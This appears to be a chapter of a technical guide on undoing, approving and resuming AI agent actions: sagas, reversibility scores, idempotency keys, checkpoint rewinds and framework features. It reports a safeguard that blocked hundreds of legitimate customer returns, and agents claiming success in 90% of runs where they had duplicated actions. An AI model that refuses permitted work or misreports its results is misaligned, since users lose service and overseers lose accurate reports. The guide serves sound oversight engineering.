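The following invented run includes restorable, partly compensable and irreversible actions. Priya asks her agent to arrange a visit by Dana, and the agent takes these steps:

```
step   action                               saved for the undo
1      edit visits/dana.md                  copy of the old file
2      insert row 512 in the visits table   the row number
3      book a hotel for 14 May, €200        booking H-8841, €40 to cancel
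4      e-mail the dates to Dana             message text and recipient
```

An hour later Priya notices that the visit is on 14 June. The harness undoes the steps in reverse order:

| Step | What the harness does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sends Dana a correction | Dana has both messages, and may have bought a train ticket for May |
| 3 | Cancels booking H-8841 | The €40 fee and the hotel's record of a cancelled booking |
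| 2 | Deletes row 512 | Any copy of the row in a backup or report |
| 1 | Puts back the old file | Nothing, if nobody else has edited the file since |

The correction should tell Dana only that the dates were wrong. If it also said that the hotel booking was cancelled, and the cancellation then failed, Dana would have received a second false message. A harness could avoid this risk by sending the correction last, but Dana would then have more time to buy a ticket for the wrong dates.

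If the hotel's server is down and all three attempts to cancel fail, the harness should keep row 512 and pass the problem to Priya. Deleting the row anyway would leave the company with a live booking and no record of the visit.

If the harness had held the e-mail until Priya had looked at the plan, Dana would have received nothing and only the €40 fee would have been lost. Holding the booking as well would have saved the fee but risked losing the room.

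### How often recovery works

Researchers have measured these mechanisms less directly than a developer might hope. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. It pairs every operation with a compensation, an action that reverses or offsets it, and records the operation's inputs, result, reasons and dependent operations. For travel bookings, it also keeps confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines. Separate agents with short inputs check each result, and a failed check triggers the compensations.

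The tests covered four planning problems and produced worked cases instead of recovery rates. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident triples the driving times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already reached it at 12:40. A permanent log of completed actions guards against this mistake. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible. No test measured how often SagaLLM cancels the other bookings when a real one fails.

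*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. A model that has just become confused during a complicated failure is poorly suited to this task. Handlers written in advance, like Cloudflare's, avoid the problem.

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a team of agents that detects, diagnoses and repairs failures in cloud services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS undoes a repair. STRATUS divides the repair into short transactions and keeps a stack of its actions. After each transaction, it uses a score for the severity of the failure to decide whether to keep the changes. If it rejects them, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the most recent. STRATUS can then try a different repair without the damage from the last attempt.

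*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, reports that STRATUS's success rate at repairs was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks. This suggests that an undo function can help an agent both limit damage and solve problems. But the figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the undo function contributed or how often it worked.

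*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats each cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result as a transaction. The agent only adds to its workspace, and leaves out the files and messages of a failed attempt so that later steps don't build on them. On 104 data-analysis tasks with the model Qwen3.5, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gap narrowed to 3.2 points and the cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

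In a smaller test on one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could change the workspace and memory instead of being discarded. These are again task scores, and the tasks required no changes to outside systems.

Mohammadi and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery. They simulated customer service for a shop and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. A run counted as clean if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or half-finished changes. In a separate test, they cancelled transactions that included an e-mail and counted how many e-mails went out anyway.

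| Method | Clean runs | E-mails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel each call | 0–7% | 0 |
| Saga compensation | 0–7% | 400 |
| No recovery method | 0–7% | 500 |

The first column uses 30 tasks per method, and Atomix leads checkpoints by only one task. A saga can cancel every step correctly and still leave the task unfinished, so the low score for sagas doesn't mean that compensation failed to undo things. Faults were so frequent that a task of ten calls would avoid them all only about 3% of the time.

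The second column is the stronger result. Sagas let most of the e-mails out because they act only after an e-mail has been sent, and checkpoints let out 200 because the replay sent them again. Every method delivered all 500 intended e-mails, so Atomix didn't achieve its zero by blocking everything. But when the researchers misclassified the e-mail tool, Atomix let 300 of 500 through. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, and commercial products might do better.

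### Asking before an irreversible action

If the harness has the class of an action before it runs, it can ask a person to approve the irreversible ones and let the others through. Kang and colleagues' POLAR calculates a reversibility score for this purpose. Someone who knows the tools writes down how each one can be undone and a weight w between 0 and 1 for how certain the entry is:

| How the tool can be undone | Score |
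|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while a condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| Its effect leaves the system | 0 |

If an undo takes several steps, its score is that of the lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo. In Dana's case, the file edit might score 1.0 and the new row 0.99. The hotel booking, with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2 (€40 of €200), would score 0.76, so POLAR would block it. It would also block the e-mail, which scores 0.

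Kang and colleagues tested these refusals with six models on simulated customer service. Average task scores rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and company, with the largest gains for weaker models at the airline. At the shop, scores usually fell, and gpt-oss-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process a return and 103 to process an exchange, both of which customers legitimately ask for.

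It is also unclear whether the classes caused the gains. At the airline, a version of POLAR that had almost no undo entries and refused nearly every change did as well as the full version. The researchers had no record of which blocked calls would have done harm, so they don't claim that POLAR prevented any harm.

These results are a reason to ask for approval instead of refusing. An irreversible action can still be exactly what the customer wants. POLAR has a setting that checks the customer's recent messages for consent and asks for it if there is none, but Kang and colleagues withhold the scores for this setting because their records conflict.

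Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, also describes a system that can do more than allow or refuse a proposed action. It can pause the action, pass it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action's arguments, wait for a condition, or roll back an effect. To make rollback possible, Tallam requires every action with side effects to come with instructions for compensating for it, and notes that current agent software lacks these. In tests, the part that makes the decisions took a few millionths of a second, but Tallam hasn't yet tested the whole design with working agents.

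A developer could combine these ideas in a simple set of rules:

| Class at the moment of the call | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Restorable | Saves the old state and runs the call |
| Compensable | Logs what the compensation needs and runs the call |
| Partly compensable | Runs the call if the loss is below a limit, otherwise asks |
| Irreversible | Holds the call until the end of the run, then asks |

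These rules produce few prompts, which helps because people approve routine ones without much thought. Holding the irreversible calls until the end also lets the person see the whole run before deciding whether to approve them. The danger is that a tool is misclassified, as the test with 300 stray e-mails showed. An unclassified tool should therefore count as irreversible until someone has worked out how to undo its actions.

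## Resuming an agent after a rollback

After a rollback, the agent's task is usually unfinished, so the harness has to resume the agent. The simplest way is to return it to a checkpoint from before the mistake and let it continue. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but none of those runs had changed a shared or outside system. An agent that has paid someone or edited a colleague's file resumes with outdated information. It may repeat an action that has already taken effect, make the same mistake again, or overwrite other people's later changes.

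### A payment made twice

Ordinary programs also have to deal with requests that may or may not have gone through. If a payment request times out, the program can't tell whether the bank never received it or only the reply got lost. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the program sends with the request:

```
first request    pay Bob $500, key 7f3a    bank pays and stores the result under 7f3a
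second request   pay Bob $500, key 7f3a    bank finds 7f3a and returns the stored result
```

The program can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer, as long as it sends the same key each time. A language model that returns to a checkpoint writes a new request, and may write a new key too. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example, to which the identifiers below are an invented addition:

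1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The model makes up the reference 7f3a and proposes a transfer of $500 to Bob. The bank pays.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint. The conversation no longer contains the transfer or its reference.
5. The model proposes the transfer again, this time with the reference c912. The bank has no record of c912, so it pays another $500.

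Bob now has $1,000. The mistake is hard to find because the bank's records show two ordinary payments with different references. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably prevent this mistake, since tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output.

In a test by Zheng and colleagues, all ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten without one. The test was small. It used Claude Code running on a single model, Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank and a checkpoint just before the payment. The result is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but it doesn't show how often restores cause them in ordinary use.

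The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of similar faults in all of them. CrewAI users, for example, reported that agents ran twice and resent e-mails. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Much of the evidence comes from bug reports and forum posts, and some of the repeated calls followed an approval or a retry rather than a restore. The survey shows that the faults are widespread, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

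A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. If a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and the harness then returns the agent to the moment after the approval, the agent still has the approval but no record of the deletion. In the same test bed, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every used one.

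### Who should keep the key

Agents are much better at reusing a key when it is still in their conversation. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and e-mail, with faults that left the agent unsure whether a request had taken effect. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In one set of tests, the first request had timed out but was still on its way. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries without causing a duplicate. They changed the key in only two retries, and both caused duplicates. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time.

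Before it retries, an agent can also check whether the first request worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that a wrapper that forces this check substantially reduced duplicates. The check would have helped in Bob's case, because the first transfer was complete and the bank could have confirmed it.

The check fails if the first request is still on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends another, and then the first one arrives. In Li's tests, the six strongest models almost never duplicated an action when only the reply had been lost (0.5% of runs), but they did so in 56% of runs when the request itself was late. Li proves that checking cannot prevent this unless the delay has a known limit. The agent can't tell a late request from one that never arrived, so if it eventually retries lost requests, it will also retry late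 ones.

Waiting before the check helps only if the delay is short. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got 84% of runs right and took 50 minutes on average. A harness that attached the keys itself got 94% right in a minute and a half.

Reusing a key is also harder when the agent rewrites the request. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps, mostly for shopping. A program might add a product to the cart, save an address and then fail on the order. The agent gets an error message, writes a new program and runs it, although the first two steps have already taken effect. The new attempts did harm in 30 of 143 such cases. After adjustment, the estimated rate for the whole collection from which the cases were sampled is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20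 of the 30 harmful cases, the agent repeated an effect. A key would not prevent the other ten, in which the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

In a pilot with 17 of these cases, the researchers required the model to label each operation with an identifier. The number of harmful continuations fell only from six to five, because the model often gave the same operation a new identifier. The pilot used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so a stronger model might do better. But the researchers also cite crash tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, the developers of Atomix, in which agents created a new identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

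The harness could instead compute the key from the call itself, so that two transfers of $500 to Bob would always have the same key. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, depending on how strictly the harness compared the arguments. In 30 cases, 23 of them harmless, it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent may have to add the same product again after emptying a cart. The text of a call doesn't show whether it repeats an old operation or starts a new one.

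These results suggest that the harness should assign the keys and store them where a restore can't remove them. The harness must still determine which old operation, if any, corresponds to a restored agent's new call.

### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose making that decision with ACRFence, which keeps a log of every irreversible tool call outside the agent's state. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change between calls, such as reference numbers and times, and compares those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the recipient and the amount.

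| Call after the restore | What ACRFence does |
|---|---|
| Transfer $500 to Bob, new reference | Returns the recorded result without paying again (replay) |
| Transfer $500 to Lena | Blocks the call, shows the earlier transfer, and requires the agent to declare a new branch (fork) |
| Delete a record with an approval that the agent has used | Tells the agent that the approval is no longer valid |

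With replay, the agent continues as though its second request had worked, and Bob keeps $500. The fork is for when the agent has good reason to act differently this time. Declaring a branch doesn't bring back the money already sent to Bob, so someone may also have to arrange a compensating action.

The researchers demonstrated the fault in experiments but haven't implemented and tested ACRFence, their remedy. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call. For example, if a user owes Bob two payments of $500, the model might mistake the second for a repeat of the first, and Bob wouldn't receive it. The harness could reduce this risk by logging which item of the user's request each payment belongs to.

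### A second attempt with the same plan

A restored agent receives the same input that led to its mistake, so it may well make the mistake again. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that gives the agent a note about the failed attempt. It works like this:

1. Before each call to the model, AgentRewind saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace together.
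2. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next.
3. The agent chooses one and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which idea proved wrong.
4. AgentRewind restores the files and the conversation to that checkpoint and adds the notes from all abandoned attempts.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave alone. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate them but couldn't reproduce their contents. One that started the task from scratch got the files back but lost its repairs to the library, and it still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point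 just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, and used the right setting because it had a note not to use the wrong one.

The researchers compared these three approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and on their own benchmark, MettleBench, which has 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Agents that started again received notes on their earlier failures.

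| Benchmark and model | Carry on | Start again | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

AgentRewind's gain over carrying on is large on MettleBench but only four of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench. With GPT-5.4 mini, its lead over starting again could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues continued each of 50 stuck runs both with and without AgentRewind. Agents completed 15 of the tasks with it and four without.

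They also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Doesn't restore the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Doesn't carry notes forward | 51.2% |
| Doesn't restore the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files gave a worse result than not rewinding, because the abandoned changes were still in the files. Rewinding without notes was also worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent forgot what it had learned and repeated its mistakes.

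On MettleBench, AgentRewind benefited from feedback that many developers can't provide. After every rejected attempt, the evaluator described the first unmet requirement, which helped the agent recognise that it was stuck. The runs had no limit on time, steps or tokens, and the paper doesn't report what the extra attempts cost. Connecting AgentRewind to a new harness took 150 to 300 lines of code.

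AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. It doesn't repeat calls from before the checkpoint, because it reads their results from its log. But if the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, the restored conversation doesn't contain it, and the agent may pay again. The agent's note might mention the payment, but it is the agent's own account and could be wrong. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. The harness should add its own list of completed actions to the note.

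### Changes that others have made since

Restoring files as well as the conversation is safe only if nobody else has changed them. Suppose that an agent and Priya are both working on a budget:

```
10:00   version 12   the harness saves a checkpoint
10:05   version 13   the agent enters the travel costs in the wrong row
10:20   version 14   Priya corrects the salaries
10:30   version 15   the harness restores the file as it was in version 12
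```

The restore removes both the agent's mistake and Priya's correction. It can also remove other agents' work. Zheng and colleagues cite a report from the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, that undoing one agent's changes also reverted those of unrelated agents.

Version numbers let the harness detect the conflict. If the file is still at version 13, nobody has saved a change since the agent did, and the harness can restore version 12. If the file is at version 14, the harness should reverse only the agent's change, and only if nobody has since edited the row the agent changed.

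Even this can leave an error. If Priya had read the agent's figure and typed a total based on it, removing the figure would make her total wrong. The harness can't detect this from the version numbers, so it should tell Priya what it has reversed.

The restored agent also has version 12 of the file in its conversation, although the file has since changed. It should read the file again before it writes. Someone may save another change between the read and the write, so the program that stores the file can reject any write that doesn't name the current version.

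### Checking a restore or merge in advance

Some agents fork a run from one checkpoint to explore several options, then merge the branches. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether the harness can permit one of these operations.

In one example, an agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. Then it returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L and asks to merge that branch into its current work. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment. A harness that relied on it might ask for approval again, or let the agent order a second laptop from L.

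The method relies on a record that the agent can't change. It contains:

- the possible steps of the task, and the results that must remain achievable
- which calls refer to the same action, so that "approve the purchase" in the restored branch counts as the approval already given
- what the harness has authorised so far and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to a call that is under way when the fork, restore or merge happens

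The researchers prove that a checker needs all four. Without any one of them, two situations that require opposite verdicts can look identical. With the full record, the check goes like this:

1. List every order in which the remaining calls could complete the task.
2. Remove the orders that break a rule.
3. Remove any order that would, at some point, leave a required result with no permitted way to reach it.
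4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.
5. If no order is left, refuse the operation. Otherwise allow exactly the orders that remain.

Step 3 matters because two plans can each be acceptable but impossible to offer together. Suppose a software team needs both a normal release, with approval before deployment, and an emergency release, with a report after deployment. Letting the agent deploy first prevents it from completing a normal release properly, but if the harness forbids deploying first, an emergency release is impossible, so the check rejects the combined plan. The team could solve this by having the agent declare the kind of release first.

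A verdict holds only for the record it is based on. If another call goes through between the check and the merge, the harness has to check again. It then switches to the new rules in a single step, so that each call falls entirely under either the old rules or the new ones.

Proofs, partly machine-checked in Lean, and 19 tests of the program support the method, but Zheng and colleagues haven't reported using it with working agents. The check took at most 53 milliseconds for tasks with up to 128 possible results. However, the number of possible orders can grow quickly, from 720 for six calls that can happen in any order to 3.6 million for ten. The harness must also know the possible calls in advance, so the method suits a purchasing procedure better than an agent that makes up its steps as it goes. The method decides only which actions may follow, so it wouldn't help combine two versions of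 Priya's budget.

### The record needed to resume

A developer without such a checker can still avoid many of these faults by keeping a record like this one:

```
committed effects   transfer of $500 to Bob, key 7f3a, completed 10:04
                    laptop order to supplier R, key b20e, sent 10:06, no answer yet
used approvals      no. 17, for the transfer to Bob, used 10:04
                    no. 18, for one laptop, used 10:06
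version numbers     budget.xlsx: 12 at the checkpoint, 13 after the agent's edit, 14 now
open branches       A: order from supplier L, not started
                    B: order from supplier R, waiting for an answer
```

The harness must store this record outside the checkpoint. Otherwise a restore would return the record to its earlier state along with the agent.

Before the agent continues, the harness adds the committed effects to the agent's input and marks the used approvals as invalid. It also compares the version numbers and has the agent reread anything that has changed. Even if the model ignores the committed effects, the harness can check each new call against them and refuse, for example, a second transfer to Bob.

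The laptop order needs more care, because nobody knows yet whether supplier R has received it. If the supplier's system accepts keys, the harness can send the order again with key b20e. If it doesn't, the harness should hold both branches until someone asks the supplier, since starting branch A could leave the school with two laptops.

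## What agent frameworks offer now

Most developers start with a framework (a library that supplies the agent loop) or a finished agent whose settings they can change, rather than writing a harness from scratch. Their choice affects how much code they still have to write to record, block and undo the agent's actions.

LangChain's LangGraph lets a developer build an agent as a graph whose nodes call models and tools. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) are general libraries for building agents. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK lets developers build other agents on Claude Code's harness. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is for testing agents.

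All of these frameworks change quickly. OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 of its Python SDK on 24 November 2026, twelve minor versions after the one it announced in April.

### Six questions

The table shows what each framework offers as of 2026. "Own code" means the developer has to write the function, though the framework may provide a place to attach it.

| Can a developer ... | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Code and Agent SDK | Google ADK | Inspect |
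|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recover the exact model input of a past action? | Partly, from the saved state | Yes, from the default trace | Partly, from the conversation | Partly, from the session log | Yes, from the transcript |
| rerun from that point with a change? | Yes, from a checkpoint | Own code | Only from a user's prompt | Only from a user's request | Can redirect a live run |
| deny a call because of earlier steps? | Own code | Own code | Auto mode or own code | Own code | A person or own code |
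| restore files? | Own code | Yes, in a sandbox workspace | Only edits by the file tools | Only files saved in the session | Can start again in a fresh sandbox |
| reverse outside effects? | Own code | Own code | Own code | Own code | Own code |
| connect each denial or undo to the trace? | Forks | Guardrail results | Refusals, in the conversation | Rewinds | Operators' interventions |

The row on outside effects is the same for every framework. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* tells developers whose tools interact with outside systems that "it is your responsibility to handle the restoration of those systems". Even with a service like Cloudflare's rollback handlers, a developer has to write each reversal.

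### Returning to an earlier step

LangGraph gives the finest control over where a rerun begins. LangChain's *Use time travel* describes replay, which continues from an earlier checkpoint with nothing changed, and fork, which continues from one after the developer has changed the saved state. In both, LangGraph reuses the stored results of the nodes before the checkpoint and reruns the nodes after it.

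A replay runs the nodes after the checkpoint again, including their model calls and requests to outside services, though a developer could take the word "replay" to mean playing back a recording. If the original run paid Bob $500 after the checkpoint, a replay will attempt the payment again. This is one way to get the duplicate tool calls that Zheng and colleagues found reported across frameworks.

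A fork can avoid this if the developer knows which effects have already happened. LangGraph lets the developer insert a result under the name of a node, and then continues from the node that follows it. Adapted to Bob's payment, the code might look like this:

```
fork = graph.update_state(
    before_payment.config,
    {"receipt": "$500 to Bob, key 7f3a, completed 10:04"},
    as_node="pay",
)
graph.invoke(None, fork)
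```

LangGraph then treats the node `pay` as finished and doesn't run it. The developer has to do this for every effect that a rerun would repeat, and get the receipt from outside the restored state.

After restoring a checkpoint, LangGraph pauses and asks for approval again if the node that requests it comes after the checkpoint. If the node comes before the checkpoint, the saved state includes the old answer, so the agent can continue with an approval it has already used.

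Which checkpoints are available also depends on how the developer set up the graph before the failure. An agent's graph can contain a subgraph, for example one that searches the customer database. By default, LangGraph saves a single checkpoint for the whole subgraph. If the agent in the Meyer run had searched the database and chosen customer 17 inside a subgraph, the developer could return to the moment before the search, but not to the moment between the search and the choice. Giving the subgraph its own checkpointer, the component that saves checkpoints, removes this limit.

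Claude Code and Google's ADK can both rewind a session to one of the user's messages. According to Anthropic, each prompt creates a checkpoint in Claude Code, and after restoring the conversation the user can edit the old prompt and send it again. In ADK, the developer chooses a request to undo, and every later request is undone with it. After requests A, B and C, for example, undoing B also undoes C and restores the state after A. This works well in a conversation with many short turns. If an agent takes twelve steps in response to one request, however, neither tool can rewind it to step 4.

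OpenAI's SDK keeps the data for a rerun but doesn't offer the same control. OpenAI's *Results and state* lists a history that developers can use for a replay and a saved state for runs awaiting approval. A developer could cut the history off before the step in question, change an entry and start a new run from the edited history.

To work out what the model received at that step, the developer needs to know how the framework builds the model's input from its records. Claude Code can replace part of a long conversation with a summary, while the original messages stay in the session's transcript. A developer reading that transcript might conclude that the model overlooked Jana Meyer's e-mail address, even though the model had received only a summary that omitted it. ADK keeps rewound requests in its log but leaves them out of the model's next input. In LangGraph, a node assembles the input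 from the state saved in the checkpoint and may use only part of that state.

OpenAI's default trace and Inspect's transcript avoid this problem because they record the model calls themselves. OpenAI's SDK stores the input and output of each call unless the developer turns off sensitive data recording.

### What a rewind leaves unchanged

Claude Code has the most detailed list of limits, and it shows how many ways there are for a file to escape a rewind. Suppose an agent has worked on a small project, and the user then chooses to restore both code and conversation:

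| Change | What the rewind does |
|---|---|
| The agent edited `report.py` with its editing tool | Restores the old version |
| The agent ran `rm old-data.csv` in the shell | Leaves the file deleted |
| A subagent working in the background edited `tests.py` | Leaves the edit in place |
| The agent edited a settings file that is a link to another location | Skips the file and shows a warning |
| The user edited `notes.md` in another program | Normally leaves the edit in place |

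Anthropic writes that changes made by shell commands "cannot be undone through rewind". Suppose an agent edits `report.py` with its file-editing tool and deletes `old-data.csv` with a shell command. Rewinding would restore `report.py` and the earlier conversation but not `old-data.csv`, so the agent would continue as though the deleted file still existed. A user who checked only `report.py` would think the rewind had worked.

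Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic recommends Git, the standard version-control program, for permanent history. Like Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK doesn't track every file change. It tracks only changes made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

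According to Google's 2025 documentation, its command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, copies the project's files into a separate Git repository before a file-editing tool runs. The `/restore` command puts the files and the conversation back and proposes the same edit again. Because the copy covers the whole project and not just the edited file, restoring it can also reverse what a shell command did to the project's files after the copy, but it can erase a colleague's work from that period too. Users had to switch the feature on. Cursor's checkpoints were closer to Claude Code's, since they covered the agent's changes and not the user's own edits, but the report from its forum shows that this doesn't always keep one agent's changes separate from another's.

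OpenAI's SDK can save a whole workspace. Since the version that OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced in April, an agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and shell. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* distinguishes three kinds of saved state:

| Saved state | What it brings back |
|---|---|
| Run state | The conversation, the state of the tools, approvals, and which agent was active |
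| Session state | A connection to an existing sandbox |
| Snapshot | Saved workspace files, as the start of a new sandbox |

Only the snapshot is meant for starting again from saved files, and the SDK applies it only when it creates a new sandbox. If the program passes in a running sandbox, the SDK uses it as it is. A developer who loads the run state and snapshot from ten o'clock but passes in the live sandbox would therefore get an agent with the ten o'clock conversation and the current files. To restore both, the developer has to start a new sandbox from the snapshot and give the agent the matching part of the conversation.

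A snapshot also leaves out mounted storage, such as a company's cloud folder the developer has attached to the workspace. If an agent deletes a contract from that folder, the snapshot can't restore it. OpenAI described sandbox agents as a beta feature in June 2026 but has since dropped that label from the guide.

Temporal, whose software keeps long-running programs going after crashes, offers an add-on that copies an agent's conversation and workspace together. It pauses the original run, takes a snapshot of the workspace and starts a second run with the same conversation and a copy of the files. The second run can use a different sandbox provider. This removes the mismatch between old conversation and new files, but it would not reverse a payment made by the original run.

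When ADK rewinds a session, it restores the state and files that belong to that session but leaves state that belongs to the user or the whole application unchanged. If the agent had stored "Meyer is customer 17" as a fact about the user, the note would remain after the rewind and could mislead the next attempt. Google also advises against rewinding an active session, because ADK updates the state, files and log separately, which could leave them inconsistent.

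Google says that after a rewind, the model "effectively forgets any interactions" from the point of return up to the next request. Developers want this after a misunderstanding in conversation, but it is dangerous after a payment unless they add the list of committed effects to the next input.

### Hooks, middleware and callbacks

Every framework in the table lets developers run their own code before a tool call. Anthropic calls this code a hook, Google a callback, LangChain middleware, OpenAI a tool guardrail, and Inspect an approver. In every framework, the harness passes the proposed call to the developer's function and acts on the result. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the function can allow the call, block it, change its arguments or add text to the conversation.

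Having a hook is not the same as having a context-based policy. The examples in the documentation are mostly output-based blocks:

- Anthropic shows a script for Claude Code that refuses a shell command if it contains `rm -rf`.
- An example for the Claude Agent SDK refuses to write to files named `.env`, where programs often keep passwords.
- OpenAI shows a tool guardrail that rejects a call if its text contains `sk-`, the first characters of many secret keys.

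Such rules are fine as short examples, but a developer who copies one and changes the pattern still has no check that can distinguish Priya's proper e-mail to Dana from the one that contains salaries.

The hook does receive enough to build such a check. In documentation from October 2025, Anthropic lists the path of the conversation file, the current folder and the permission mode among the data that each Claude Code hook receives. A simplified rule for the salary case could use the conversation file like this:

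```
def before_tool_call(call, transcript_path):
    if call.name != "send_email":
        return allow()
    for step in read_steps(transcript_path):
        if step.tool == "Read" and is_confidential(step.file):
            return deny("Rule 7: the agent read a confidential file"
                        " at step " + step.id)
    return allow()
```

The harness supplies the proposed call and the path to the conversation file. The developer has to write everything else, including the function that reads the steps and the list of confidential files. Because the rule searches for the tool named `Read`, it would miss a salary file opened with the shell command `cat salaries.csv`. It could also miss a subagent's reads, which may be recorded in a different conversation file. The developer also has to decide what happens when the conversation file is missing or damaged. Refusing the e-mail would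 be the safer default.

To enforce a freeze, the hook function would ignore the conversation and check the company's own systems to see whether a freeze is in force. The framework needs no built-in support for this, because the hook is ordinary code and can query those systems directly.

OpenAI's advice for agents that do authorised cybersecurity work comes close to a context-based policy. OpenAI tells developers to compare the target, the action, the identity behind the call and the time with a written scope that the client has approved. A separate reviewer should get the exact action and only as much context as it needs. OpenAI built a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, but developers who build applications with the SDK have to add one to their harness.

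The hook is also limited by where it runs. In March 2026, OpenAI's tool guardrails didn't cover some built-in tools, including the one that applies changes to files. A guardrail rule such as "no edits during a freeze" wouldn't have stopped edits made with that tool.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, released as a preview in October 2025, lets developers wrap their own middleware around model calls and function calls. Its Agent Governance Toolkit, from April 2026, adds an engine that checks an agent's actions against a policy before they run. With this kind of engine, developers don't have to write the code that evaluates rules. Someone still has to write the rules, and a rule about an earlier step can work only if the harness passes that step to the engine.

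If a hook changes a call and the trace keeps only the final arguments, a developer may blame the model for the hook's mistake.

### Recording denials and interventions

Inspect, from UK AISI, keeps the most complete record of what people did during a run. It logs every intervention in the transcript next to the agent's own steps. A message from the operator appears as a user message with the source "operator", so a reader can distinguish it from the original task. Inspect records an interruption as a separate event. These records help with diagnosis, because an agent that changed course at step 30 may have been following a person's instruction.

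If the operator cancels a tool call, Inspect's standard loop gives the agent a result marked "cancelled", so the call has a matching result when the next turn starts. The mark doesn't show how much of the call had already taken effect, so a developer who finds a cancelled deletion in the log still has to check the database to see what was deleted.

Agents that run their own loop need a small change before an operator can send them messages to redirect them. Without it, the operator can still watch the run, cancel a tool call or end the test.

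The other frameworks connect some of these events to the trace. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* lists guardrails as part of the default trace, along with model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents. ADK carries out a rewind as a special request, which stays in the log with the requests it undid. LangGraph's function for changing a saved state adds a branch and keeps the original history available, and LangChain warns that the function "does not roll back a thread".

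All of these entries describe the agent's side of the run. When a developer cancels a hotel booking the agent made or restores a row it deleted, the framework doesn't normally record the repair, so the developer has to link it to the original call.

### OpenTelemetry and tracing products

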